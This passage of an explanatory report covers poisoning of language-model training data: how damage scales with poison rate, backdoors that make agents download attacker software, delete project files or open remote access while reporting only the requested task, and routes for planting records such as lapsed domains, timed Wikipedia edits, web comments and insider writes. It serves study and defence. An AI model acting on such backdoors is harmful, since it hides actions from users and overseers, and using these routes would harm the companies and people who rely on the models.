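
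$$\Delta(p)=\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{poisoned}}(p)}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,p^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the rate falls. Halving the rate halves the damage if $a$ is 1, and cuts the damage to a quarter if $a$ is 2.

Standard reasoning gives $a=2$. A small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $p$. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the loss is nearly flat, so a move of that size raises the loss only in proportion to $p^2$. Halder and colleagues proved that a fractional exponent is generally impossible when the loss changes smoothly with the poisoning rate. Their language models did show fractional exponents, so they looked for a setting in which the loss does not change smoothly.

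Their solvable model is a form of linear regression with $d$ features, where each training record concerns one feature chosen at random. The chance that a clean record's size exceeds $t$ is $t^{-q}$, so extreme records are common when $q$ is small. The learner clips very large values at a limit $\tau$. A high limit preserves more of the information in rare, large records, but it also lets poisoned records distort the fit more. The best limit balances these two effects and depends on the amount of data per feature.

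When data is scarce, with only a few records per feature, the damage is

$$K\tau^{-q}+C'p\,\tau^{2}$$

where $K$ and $C'$ are constants. The first term is the cost of clipping good data and the second is the harm done by the poison. The two are of similar size when $\tau$ is proportional to $p^{-1/(q+2)}$, and the damage is then proportional to $p^{\,q/(q+2)}$.

When data is plentiful, every feature has many clean records and some poisoned ones. The damage is

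$$\left(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+Bp\,\tau\right)^{2}$$

with constants $A$ and $B$, and the best limit makes it proportional to $p^{\,2-2/q}$. If $q=2$, the exponent is 0.5 for scarce data and 1 for plentiful data. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of 100 would then cut the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, respectively. Simulations of the regression matched both formulas.

The language models tested had 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the poison was either gibberish or a switch to French. In both cases, damage on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. The exponent drifted during training, and in the gibberish runs it was higher for larger models at comparable training budgets. To connect these results with the regression, Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like the clipping limit, because a model needs longer to learn from some directions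 in its parameters than from others. The argument depends on assumptions about the shape of the loss, which they checked on one model of about 168 million parameters. The link to real language models is therefore much less certain than the regression results.

The scarce-data case partly resembles the near-constant count. When $m$ is small, $m$ poisoned records hit about $m/d$ of the features, regardless of how much clean data there is on other features. A feature with few clean records has little to outweigh even one poisoned record. A backdoor trigger is an extreme example, since no clean records contain it.

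However, the theory's exponents are positive, so if an attacker plants 250 documents and the owner keeps adding clean text, the predicted damage to the model shrinks toward zero. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor kept working under those conditions. The two results are compatible because the theory predicts the side effects on ordinary text, while Souly and colleagues measured whether the backdoor worked. So as a dataset grows, the backdoor works as well as before, but its side effects become harder to detect. With an exponent of 1, the 22-fold fall in the poisoning rate between the smallest and largest models would make the side effects 22 times smaller. That figure is only an illustration, because Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates and warn that their law may not hold at very low ones.

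### False claims and the text that contradicts them

The evidence on belief manipulation is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports experiments in which researchers planted text favouring one company or product over a competitor. They set the poison as a rate, which can be converted into a number of poisoned tokens because they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model preferred the favoured name than a clean model of the same size did.

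| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects, even though the rates differed tenfold. The match wasn't always this close. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved a 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The effect also levelled off at around 20 points, so results at the highest rates are little help in judging which measure is better. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models.

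In the experiments by Churina and colleagues, by contrast, the proportion of false text seems to have mattered a great deal. When all the new text was false, the models' preferences changed visibly after about 100,000 tokens. A full run used about 1.2 million tokens, so a run with 10% false text contained about 120,000 tokens of false text. Yet only 5–9% of the answers in those runs were false, probably because the true statements in the rest of the text counteracted the false ones.

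The difference may come from how much clean text addresses the same question. Churina and colleagues mixed their false statements with true ones about the same facts. Ordinary web text may rarely include statements about which of two car makers is better on rough roads, so a planted answer faces fewer competing statements. This would fit the toy counting model, in which only clean statements on the same subject dilute a false one.

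### Which measure fits which goal

| Attacker's goal | What mostly decides success | Does more clean data help the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a backdoor | Number of poisoned records | Hardly, if it is mixed in with the poison |
| Keep a fine-tuned backdoor hidden | Ratio of poisoned to clean examples | No, it helps the attacker |
| Spread a false claim | Share of the text on that subject | Yes, if it covers the same subject |
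| Make the whole model worse | Poisoning rate | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for backdoors, where researchers have varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for false claims, and no experiment covered here kept the number of false statements fixed while adding true ones.

If the lender collected a million transcripts instead of 100,000, it would be better protected against someone trying to make its model generally useless, but would have almost no extra protection against a fraudster with a few hundred false transcripts and a trigger. It might even be worse off, because a larger collection gives the fraudster more opportunities to insert those transcripts.

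## What do poisoned models do when people use them?

In experiments, poisoned models have given false medical information, inserted an attacker's chosen words into stories, and run an attacker's software on the computer they were working on. Most of them did about as well as clean models on standard tests. The harm depends heavily on what the model can do, because a chatbot can only mislead the person reading its answer, while a model connected to files and accounts can act before anyone reads its output.

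### False medical answers

In a widely reported study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues tested whether poisoned training data makes models give false answers. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public pretraining dataset, by inserting AI-written medical articles containing false claims. According to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, which increased harmful content by 4.8%. Writing enough text is not much of an obstacle, since the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours.

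A single patient would be unlikely to notice an increase of 4.8%. It matters mainly because a popular model answers so many questions. The false articles also made up a much larger share of the text about vaccines than of the training data as a whole, so the poisoning rate understates how one-sided the vaccine text became.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, reports that the most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models could not detect the poisoned ones. A false belief about one vaccine stays hidden unless someone asks about it, as with the lender's fees. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a report from an AI policy think tank, ranks political bias as the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations reveal it fairly easily. That may be true of political bias, which evaluators already look for, but the medical result suggests that standard evaluations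 don't easily reveal false claims on subjects nobody thought to test.

The researchers also built a check that compares medical claims in the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. That figure doesn't measure how often it flags correct answers. The check works with any model, and nobody has to know how an error got there, but it needs a reliable reference. The lender has one for its fees and interest rates, but not for whether a caller has given a good enough reason to skip a security question.

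### A chosen word in one kind of task

In *PoisonForge*, researchers planted content that appears only when a user asks for one kind of writing. The three tasks they targeted were writing a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, and a longer story from a short summary of an event. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. No special phrase is needed, so ordinary users will trigger it just by asking for the poem or story, without any help from the attacker.

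The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 other tasks. The poisoned examples made up about 1% of the training set and, in a typical case, 1.8% of its tokens. The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each model, varying the kind of content, whether it was one fixed word or anything from a category, and whether each poisoned example mentioned it once or five times.

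On the poem task, the planted content appeared in an average of 38.8% of outputs. The headline result is higher because it uses each model's most vulnerable version, which passed 70% in 11 of the 12 models. The highest figure was 91.5%, for a version of Qwen-3-8B that had learned to mention years. An attacker who couldn't try out several versions first would probably get a result closer to the average. The success rate also fell as outputs got longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. Model size made no consistent difference.

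The models behaved almost normally on other tasks. Across 50 tasks not used in training, the planted content appeared in 0.47% of outputs on average, though the rate was about 1.3% for Mistral-7B and about 1.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.4.

The design favoured the attacker in one respect, because the 20 ordinary tasks did not overlap with the target tasks. The 10 poisoned examples were therefore the only examples of their task in the fine-tuning data, and nothing there showed the model what a normal poem looked like. The lender has thousands of genuine conversations about late payments, so 10 planted ones would probably have much less effect. A new product with only a handful of genuine transcripts would be more vulnerable.

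Adding a year to a poem is harmless, but the same kind of change could put one debt adviser's name into replies about missed payments. The researchers had calculated the loss only on the model's answers, as is common in fine-tuning. The attack's success fell substantially when they calculated it on the whole example, including the instruction. The lender could make this simple change without knowing what anyone had planted.

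### Agents that run an attacker's software

An agent is a model that acts through tools, which let it run commands, edit files or send requests to other software. A customer can still check a false answer, but an agent has usually already taken the wrong action by the time someone reviews its work.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether someone who can only add text to the pretraining data could plant such an action. They pretrained models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on the command line. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent would try to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. This would give the attacker whatever access the agent had,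 and the attacker could later change the program without touching the model.

The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which people at that company might supply themselves by asking for help with their own files. The table shows the share of triggered requests for which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

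| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare characters in a document |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts raises these numbers a lot. If every attempt carried the same risk, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for a company with hundreds of staff using the agent, but it overstates the risk to one person making one request.

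The amount of poison was also large. A rate of 0.1% meant 100 million tokens, which *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) estimates at 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The 1.4% comes from a single training run with the weaker, rare-character trigger. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the file-path test with less poison, so the 92.7% is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with only a few thousand pages.

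All three models trained on the same number of tokens with the same share of poison, so the rise down each column reflects model size. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. They expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested models only up to 4 billion parameters.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on a second set. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, they began their commands correctly 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

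### Coding agents that arrive already poisoned

A company can also download a model that someone else has poisoned. Developers share checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) on public websites, and anyone can fine-tune one and publish the result. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the post's contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures how reliably this kind of attack works.

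Syros and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process and then publishes the checkpoint. This is a much stronger position than planting records in someone else's bucket. They fine-tuned models of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean records of solved coding tasks, plus poisoned records in which the agent meets a trigger while reading a file or a tool's output. The poisoned agents learned one of three actions:

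- delete all the files in the project;
- send the attacker a copy of every command the user types from then on;
- open a connection that lets the attacker control the machine.

In the last two cases, the agent can still finish the job the user asked for. It may mention only that job in its closing message, so the user has no obvious reason to investigate.

The researchers tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five real open-source projects that the models had not trained on. With 600 poisoned records, the attack succeeded in 86–100% of trials on familiar tasks but only 33–63% on the unfamiliar projects. With 1,200 records, the success rate on the unfamiliar projects rose to 84–95%. In tests of the second action, the attack never succeeded on those projects with 240 or fewer records.

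These are large amounts of poison. Syros and colleagues report poisoning rates of 25% and 50% for their two main settings, but they calculate those rates relative to the original clean records alone, and they add a matching clean example for every poisoned one. The poison made up about 17% and 25% of all the training data. The number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Either way, the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to make models write gibberish are a poor guide to how much poison it takes to make an agent reliably carry out a harmful action in a project it has never seen.

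Fine-tuning on the poisoned data made both models worse at ordinary work, but the attacker could partly repair this damage. Syros and colleagues did so with a short round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards the successful attempts. The first two columns of figures below show average scores on two benchmarks without a trigger. The last column shows how often the attack that copies the user's commands succeeded on unfamiliar projects.

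| Model | Command-line tasks | Software repairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion, poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

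Syros and colleagues emphasise that a poisoned model can outperform the clean one, which would encourage people to adopt it. The smaller poisoned model did so on one benchmark, but the original it beat had not received the extra training. The larger poisoned model scored 7 points below its original on software repairs, though the gap shrinks to about 1 point when runs that hit the time limit are excluded. A buyer who compared the two models under a time limit might notice that the poisoned one was slow, but probably wouldn't suspect an attack for that reason.

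A company that tests a poisoned model in one coding tool could miss an attack that works in another. Syros and colleagues prepared the poisoned records with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and there the two models carried out the attack in 97% and 91% of trials. The figures were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source tool, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. When the researchers made the backdoor specific to Claude Code, the attack worked there in 63% and 95% of trials but never in Pi.

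Before acting, the models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed those mentions from the training records, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore have caught these agents. But Syros and colleagues also cite work in which a poisoned model gave the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

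### Whether later training removes the behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In their coding experiment, a model that otherwise wrote secure code wrote code with security holes when given a cue such as a particular year. According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), which reviews this work, the behaviour survived three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

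The *Sleeper Agents* team had full control over the models they poisoned, whereas Hu and colleagues gave their attacker access only to the pretraining text and still found that the backdoor survived later training. In the largest model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of requests after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The first two stages included data meant to make the model safer. The trigger's success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. A company that tested for the backdoor only then would have underestimated the risk.

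Hu and colleagues think clean training may teach an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has learned about when to use them. The results in *Kerkoporta* fit that explanation, since reinforcement learning changed the attack's success by less than 2 percentage points in either model. But that training rewarded only completing coding tasks and was not meant to make the models safer. Hu and colleagues' safety data consisted of general conversations, which have little to do with downloading programs. Neither experiment tested training that specifically discourages an agent from running unknown software.

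Other backdoors have proved easier to remove, including the language-switching one that Souly and colleagues tested. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several fine-tuning attacks that simple realignment (repeating the safety training) can undo, and a later attack designed to survive it.

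The survey includes an explanation for why backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests can be fragile. When the trigger is short, the model's internal activity still mostly reflects the harmful request. Safety training uses many such requests, so it overwrites the route through which the backdoor works. By the same reasoning, a backdoor that responds to a file path would be more likely to survive safety training, because the request looks harmless and ordinary safety examples contain nothing like it. This would reconcile the two sets of results, but nobody in these studies tested both kinds of backdoor on the same model with the same safety training.

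Standard safety training might undo a backdoor that makes the lender's model help with obvious fraud. It would be much less likely to undo one that makes the model skip a security question when a caller mentions a particular branch, because nothing in that conversation looks dangerous. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is more practical to watch the agent's actions, for example by asking a person to confirm risky ones before they run, than to rely on clean data.

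### Harm outside the laboratory

The figures above come from models that researchers poisoned themselves. Alber and colleagues simulated their attack, Hu and colleagues used invented file paths, and Syros and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments and did not upload the models. These experiments show what a model may do once the poison is in its training data and it receives the right request, but not how often both happen in practice. None involved a patient, customer or programmer harmed by a poisoned model.

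Field evidence on this question is scarce and indirect. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reported in November that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use such a backdoor outside research. The backdoor is made by small changes to a model's weights (its parameters), so the finding doesn't directly concern poisoned data. On this evidence, harm to users from a poisoned model is a well-supported possibility, but no victim has been documented.

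The lack of a victim is only weak reassurance, because harm from false answers would be very hard to trace. TechSpot points out that a great deal of medical misinformation is already online and may have entered training data by accident. A patient who received bad advice about a vaccine could not tell whether it came from a planted article, an honest mistake on a website or an error by the model itself. Even the model's developer would have to find the records responsible and show that someone had planted them.

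An agent's actions leave better evidence. A download from an unfamiliar server may appear in a company's network logs, and an investigator could repeat the request on a saved copy of the model. If someone does document harm from a poisoned model, the most likely source may therefore be a coding agent. The investigator would still have to rule out prompt injection, which could make an unpoisoned agent do the same thing.

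## How do malicious records get into training data?

An attacker can post a malicious record on a public web page and wait for a crawler (a program that collects web pages) to pick it up. They can also publish it in a shared dataset, or pass it to a company as a customer or contractor. An attacker with write access to the training bucket can add the record directly. Attackers with less access usually have to plant more material, because most of it never reaches the model.

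### Pages that change after someone lists them

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so. Both exploited how people shared large datasets at the time.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because sharing the images themselves would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download each image from its original site, sometimes years after the list was published. By then, some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put a different image at the same address. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the list's creators and its later users see different content.

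At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year on lapsed domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers priced. For LAION-400M, a list of 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had already lapsed. To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

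The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays fixed in the list. The researchers therefore chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. Attempts to make the model misclassify a chosen image worked 60% of the time, and attempts to get a chosen image flagged as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks like this and found no malicious case.

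Their second method used Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer removes a false edit minutes later. The snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that 6.5% of such edits would end up in the English snapshot. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,850 edits. The researchers expected bans and edit limits to stop anyone working at a very large scale.

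Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes that let a downloader reject an altered image, although three datasets released after the paper first appeared do not. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested randomising the order of the snapshot, or holding it back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

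Wikipedia also makes up less of the training data than it used to. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. Most pretraining text now comes from ordinary web pages, and to reach those pages, an attacker needs a way to write on other people's sites.

### Comments on other people's pages

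Malicious records can get into training data through website comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, estimates how likely a planted comment is to end up in a pretraining dataset. The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced the comments on saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

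| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through about 5.5%. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is therefore

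$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 gives roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Most of those attempts would end immediately, because the page has no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is well within reach of automated software.

The true number of attempts could be higher, because the 3.4% includes all pages where the researchers detected comments, and many of those pages don't let strangers add one. In a larger sample from the same crawl, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, and these passed the filters equally often, 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments, and the crawler would have to visit the page again after the comment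 appeared. But an attacker could reduce the number of attempts by skipping pages that aren't in English, which account for much of the loss in the table.

The researchers had an AI model reword planted comments over several rounds, telling it each time which earlier attempts had survived the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate the page as a whole, so a comment of a few dozen words under a long travel article will usually pass or fail with the article.

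The 190,000 figure combines the chance of inclusion from one study with the threshold from another. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text, and nobody has shown that this is enough to create a backdoor.

Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before they train on it. In one test, random characters like those in the gibberish backdoor survived paraphrasing in only 1.2% of documents. Claims that one company was better than another, a form of belief manipulation, survived in 65.3%. When documents paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70% of them but the trigger in only 6.7%. Paraphrasing would therefore stop many backdoors but let most belief manipulation through.

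The researchers also tested online adverts, which likewise put an outsider's words on many sites at once, and found that this route doesn't work. They examined more than a million advertising slots in saved pages. Almost 93% were empty, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code, and none contained a text advert. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most adverts appeared, but usually inside a sealed frame whose text the crawler could not read. The little text that came through was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, neither of which an advertiser could have planted.

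### How much of the effect later training removes

The same researchers had poisoned models to prefer one company or product over a rival, and fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of that preference. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the preference over a clean model of the same size, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
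| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 unseen question-and-answer pairs for each pair of rivals, so a difference of one or two points means little.

Those results come from poison formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. The version without those labels looked most like an ordinary comment. It worked almost as well at first, shifting the largest model by 18.2 points, but its effect on the larger models disappeared after fine-tuning.

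Even a small shift would take many comments. The lowest rate tested, 0.001%, was about 520,000 poisoned tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments that survive filtering. At the odds above, an attacker would have to try to post on about 8 million pages for a shift of 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 after it. On this evidence, comments are a poor way to change what a finished chatbot says about a well-known company. They may work better for a subject that few pages mention, such as a small lender, or for a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, but the researchers tested neither.

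### People who poison on purpose

Some groups openly try to get bad data into AI models. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add hidden links that lead crawlers to a large supply of faulty code. Its organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). They argue that regulation can't solve the problem because the technology has already spread worldwide. Red Hot Cyber, citing *The Register*, reports that five people are behind the project, some of them employees of major US AI companies.

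Anthropic's October 2025 research with Souly and colleagues on small numbers of poisoned documents encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers. It is weak support for their plan because it concerned backdoors. The organisers want to make models worse in general, and for that goal the poisoning rate matters, so they would need a great many websites to take part. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many will, or whether AI companies can easily filter the material out.

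The Reddit forum r/poisonai also dates from January 2026, and had about 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd false stories, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally bean soup. They want to show how readily AI models present false information as fact, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Reddit has taken no action against the forum, which a spokesperson called "clearly satire" in AdNews's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

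TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoning could inadvertently harm hospitals, banks and government agencies, because they often train on narrower datasets with fewer checks, while AI companies filter their data heavily. The article adds that artists and authors have real grievances about AI training, but that spreading more false information worsens a problem critics of AI already complain about. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, agrees that people can often manipulate these systems, but doubts that this counts as resisting the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content.

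Companies do something similar for money. Moderators of a biohacking forum on Reddit told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been secretly posting there to influence chatbots (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the difference between poisoning and a brand campaign may depend on your perspective.

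### Did any of these campaigns change a model?

The best-known success of r/poisonai came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's search engine showed users the claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The answer came from Search Assist, which, according to DuckDuckGo, looks for relevant web pages and writes a short answer from them, with links to one or two sources. This is different from training a model on the story, although AdNews described the company's language model as having "absorbed" it.

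The details fit that explanation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, the answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49, alongside an unrelated ABC News report. The error came to light on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death, and DuckDuckGo fixed it soon afterwards, saying someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, adds that DuckDuckGo uses models made by other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. The hoax could have changed one of those models only if the model's maker had collected the story, trained on it and released the updated model within those three weeks.

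Another popular example has the same weakness. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a web page ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. That is much too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots probably found the page through live web search, even though Schneier's title calls it training data poisoning. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which a short text in a single comment changed what AI search tools told users, again without any training.

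None of these cases is evidence that a trained model changed. Asking the same model the same question with web search turned off would help check this. The false pages may still end up in later training data, where they would have to get past the filters and compete with accurate pages. Many accurate pages would contradict a false story about a president's death, but there might be none to contradict one about the best hot-dog eater in journalism.

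### Shared datasets

Developers also download datasets that other people have uploaded to public websites, often called dataset hubs. The lender might add a free collection of customer-service conversations to its own transcripts. Whoever published the collection wrote or chose every question, answer and label in it. A malicious publisher needs someone to pick their dataset over the alternatives, but doesn't have to get past a crawler.

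The cost estimates by Carlini and colleagues assume that dataset maintainers are honest, so they don't apply here. But the researchers' download records show how poison could spread from one dataset to another. Few people downloaded the largest image lists in full, but many used smaller collections drawn almost entirely from them. A developer may therefore train on records from a dataset they have never heard of, and checking who published the collection they downloaded would not reveal the original source.

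### Customers and contractors

Anyone can open a chat with the lender, and a few dozen poisoned records can be enough to corrupt a model during fine-tuning. But Souly and colleagues supplied complete records in their experiments, whereas a customer writes only half of each conversation. The lender wants its model to learn from the other half, which its staff write. A fraudster who wants the model to skip security questions would first have to persuade an employee to skip one, then hope the reviewer marks the reply as good.

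This gets easier once the chatbot is in use and the lender saves its conversations for the next round of training. The fraudster can then try to trick the chatbot itself into a bad reply as often as they like, with no employee there to get suspicious, and can give the bad reply a good rating. The lender can keep bad replies out of the training data by having a person review each reply first.

A contractor who labels the replies can flip the labels on real conversations in which a tired employee skipped a check, but can't invent new ones. The text of every record would be genuine, so a search for invented conversations would find nothing. The lender would have a better chance of noticing if a second person labeled a sample of the same records.

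### Writing directly to the bucket

An attacker with write permission doesn't depend on anyone else to collect or choose the records. The table compares what it would take to plant 250 records by each route.

| Route | What it would take | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Timed Wikipedia edits | About 3,850 edits, if nobody blocks them | The text of an article |
| Web comments | Attempts on about 190,000 pages | A few dozen words on someone else's page |
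| Shared dataset | One upload that a developer decides to use | Every record in the upload |
| Customer chat | At least 250 conversations that pass review | The customer's half |
| Direct write | Adding 250 records to the stored files | Every record, including the genuine ones |

The attacker may be an outsider with a leaked token that grants write access, or an employee who needs that access for their job. Their options depend on which of the lender's buckets they can write to. False transcripts added to the raw data can include staff replies, which a real customer could not write, but the transcripts still go through cleaning and review. Changes to the cleaned data skip those checks, so the attacker could even use random characters as a trigger, which a filter on web text might well have removed.

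Attackers who get into the bucket can also edit and delete records. Someone who posts a false claim on the web can't remove the accurate pages that weaken it. Suppose the lender has 40 genuine transcripts about a new type of loan and an attacker adds 10 false ones. The false ones then make up 20% of the transcripts on that loan. If the attacker also deletes the 40 genuine ones, all the transcripts on that loan are false, although the dataset of 100,000 records has shrunk by only 30. If the lender keeps its test questions in the same bucket, the attacker can also alter the reference answers, which nobody could do from a web page or a comment.

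An attacker who can write to the bucket could also replace a file shortly before the training job reads it and restore the original afterwards. Anyone who inspected the bucket the next day would find clean data, even though the model had learned from the replacement. This is split-view poisoning inside the company. The lender could detect it only if the training job checked each file's hash as it read it, or if the bucket kept old versions or a record of every write.

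An employee would have an easier time than a stranger because they know when training starts and which transcripts nobody will read again, and an edit under their own name may look like ordinary work. But they take a bigger personal risk than someone posting comments from an anonymous account, because a write to the bucket can be logged with the identity that made it. If several people share the cleaning program's credential, however, the log will show only a routine change by that program.

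## How do open buckets and leaked keys expose personal data?

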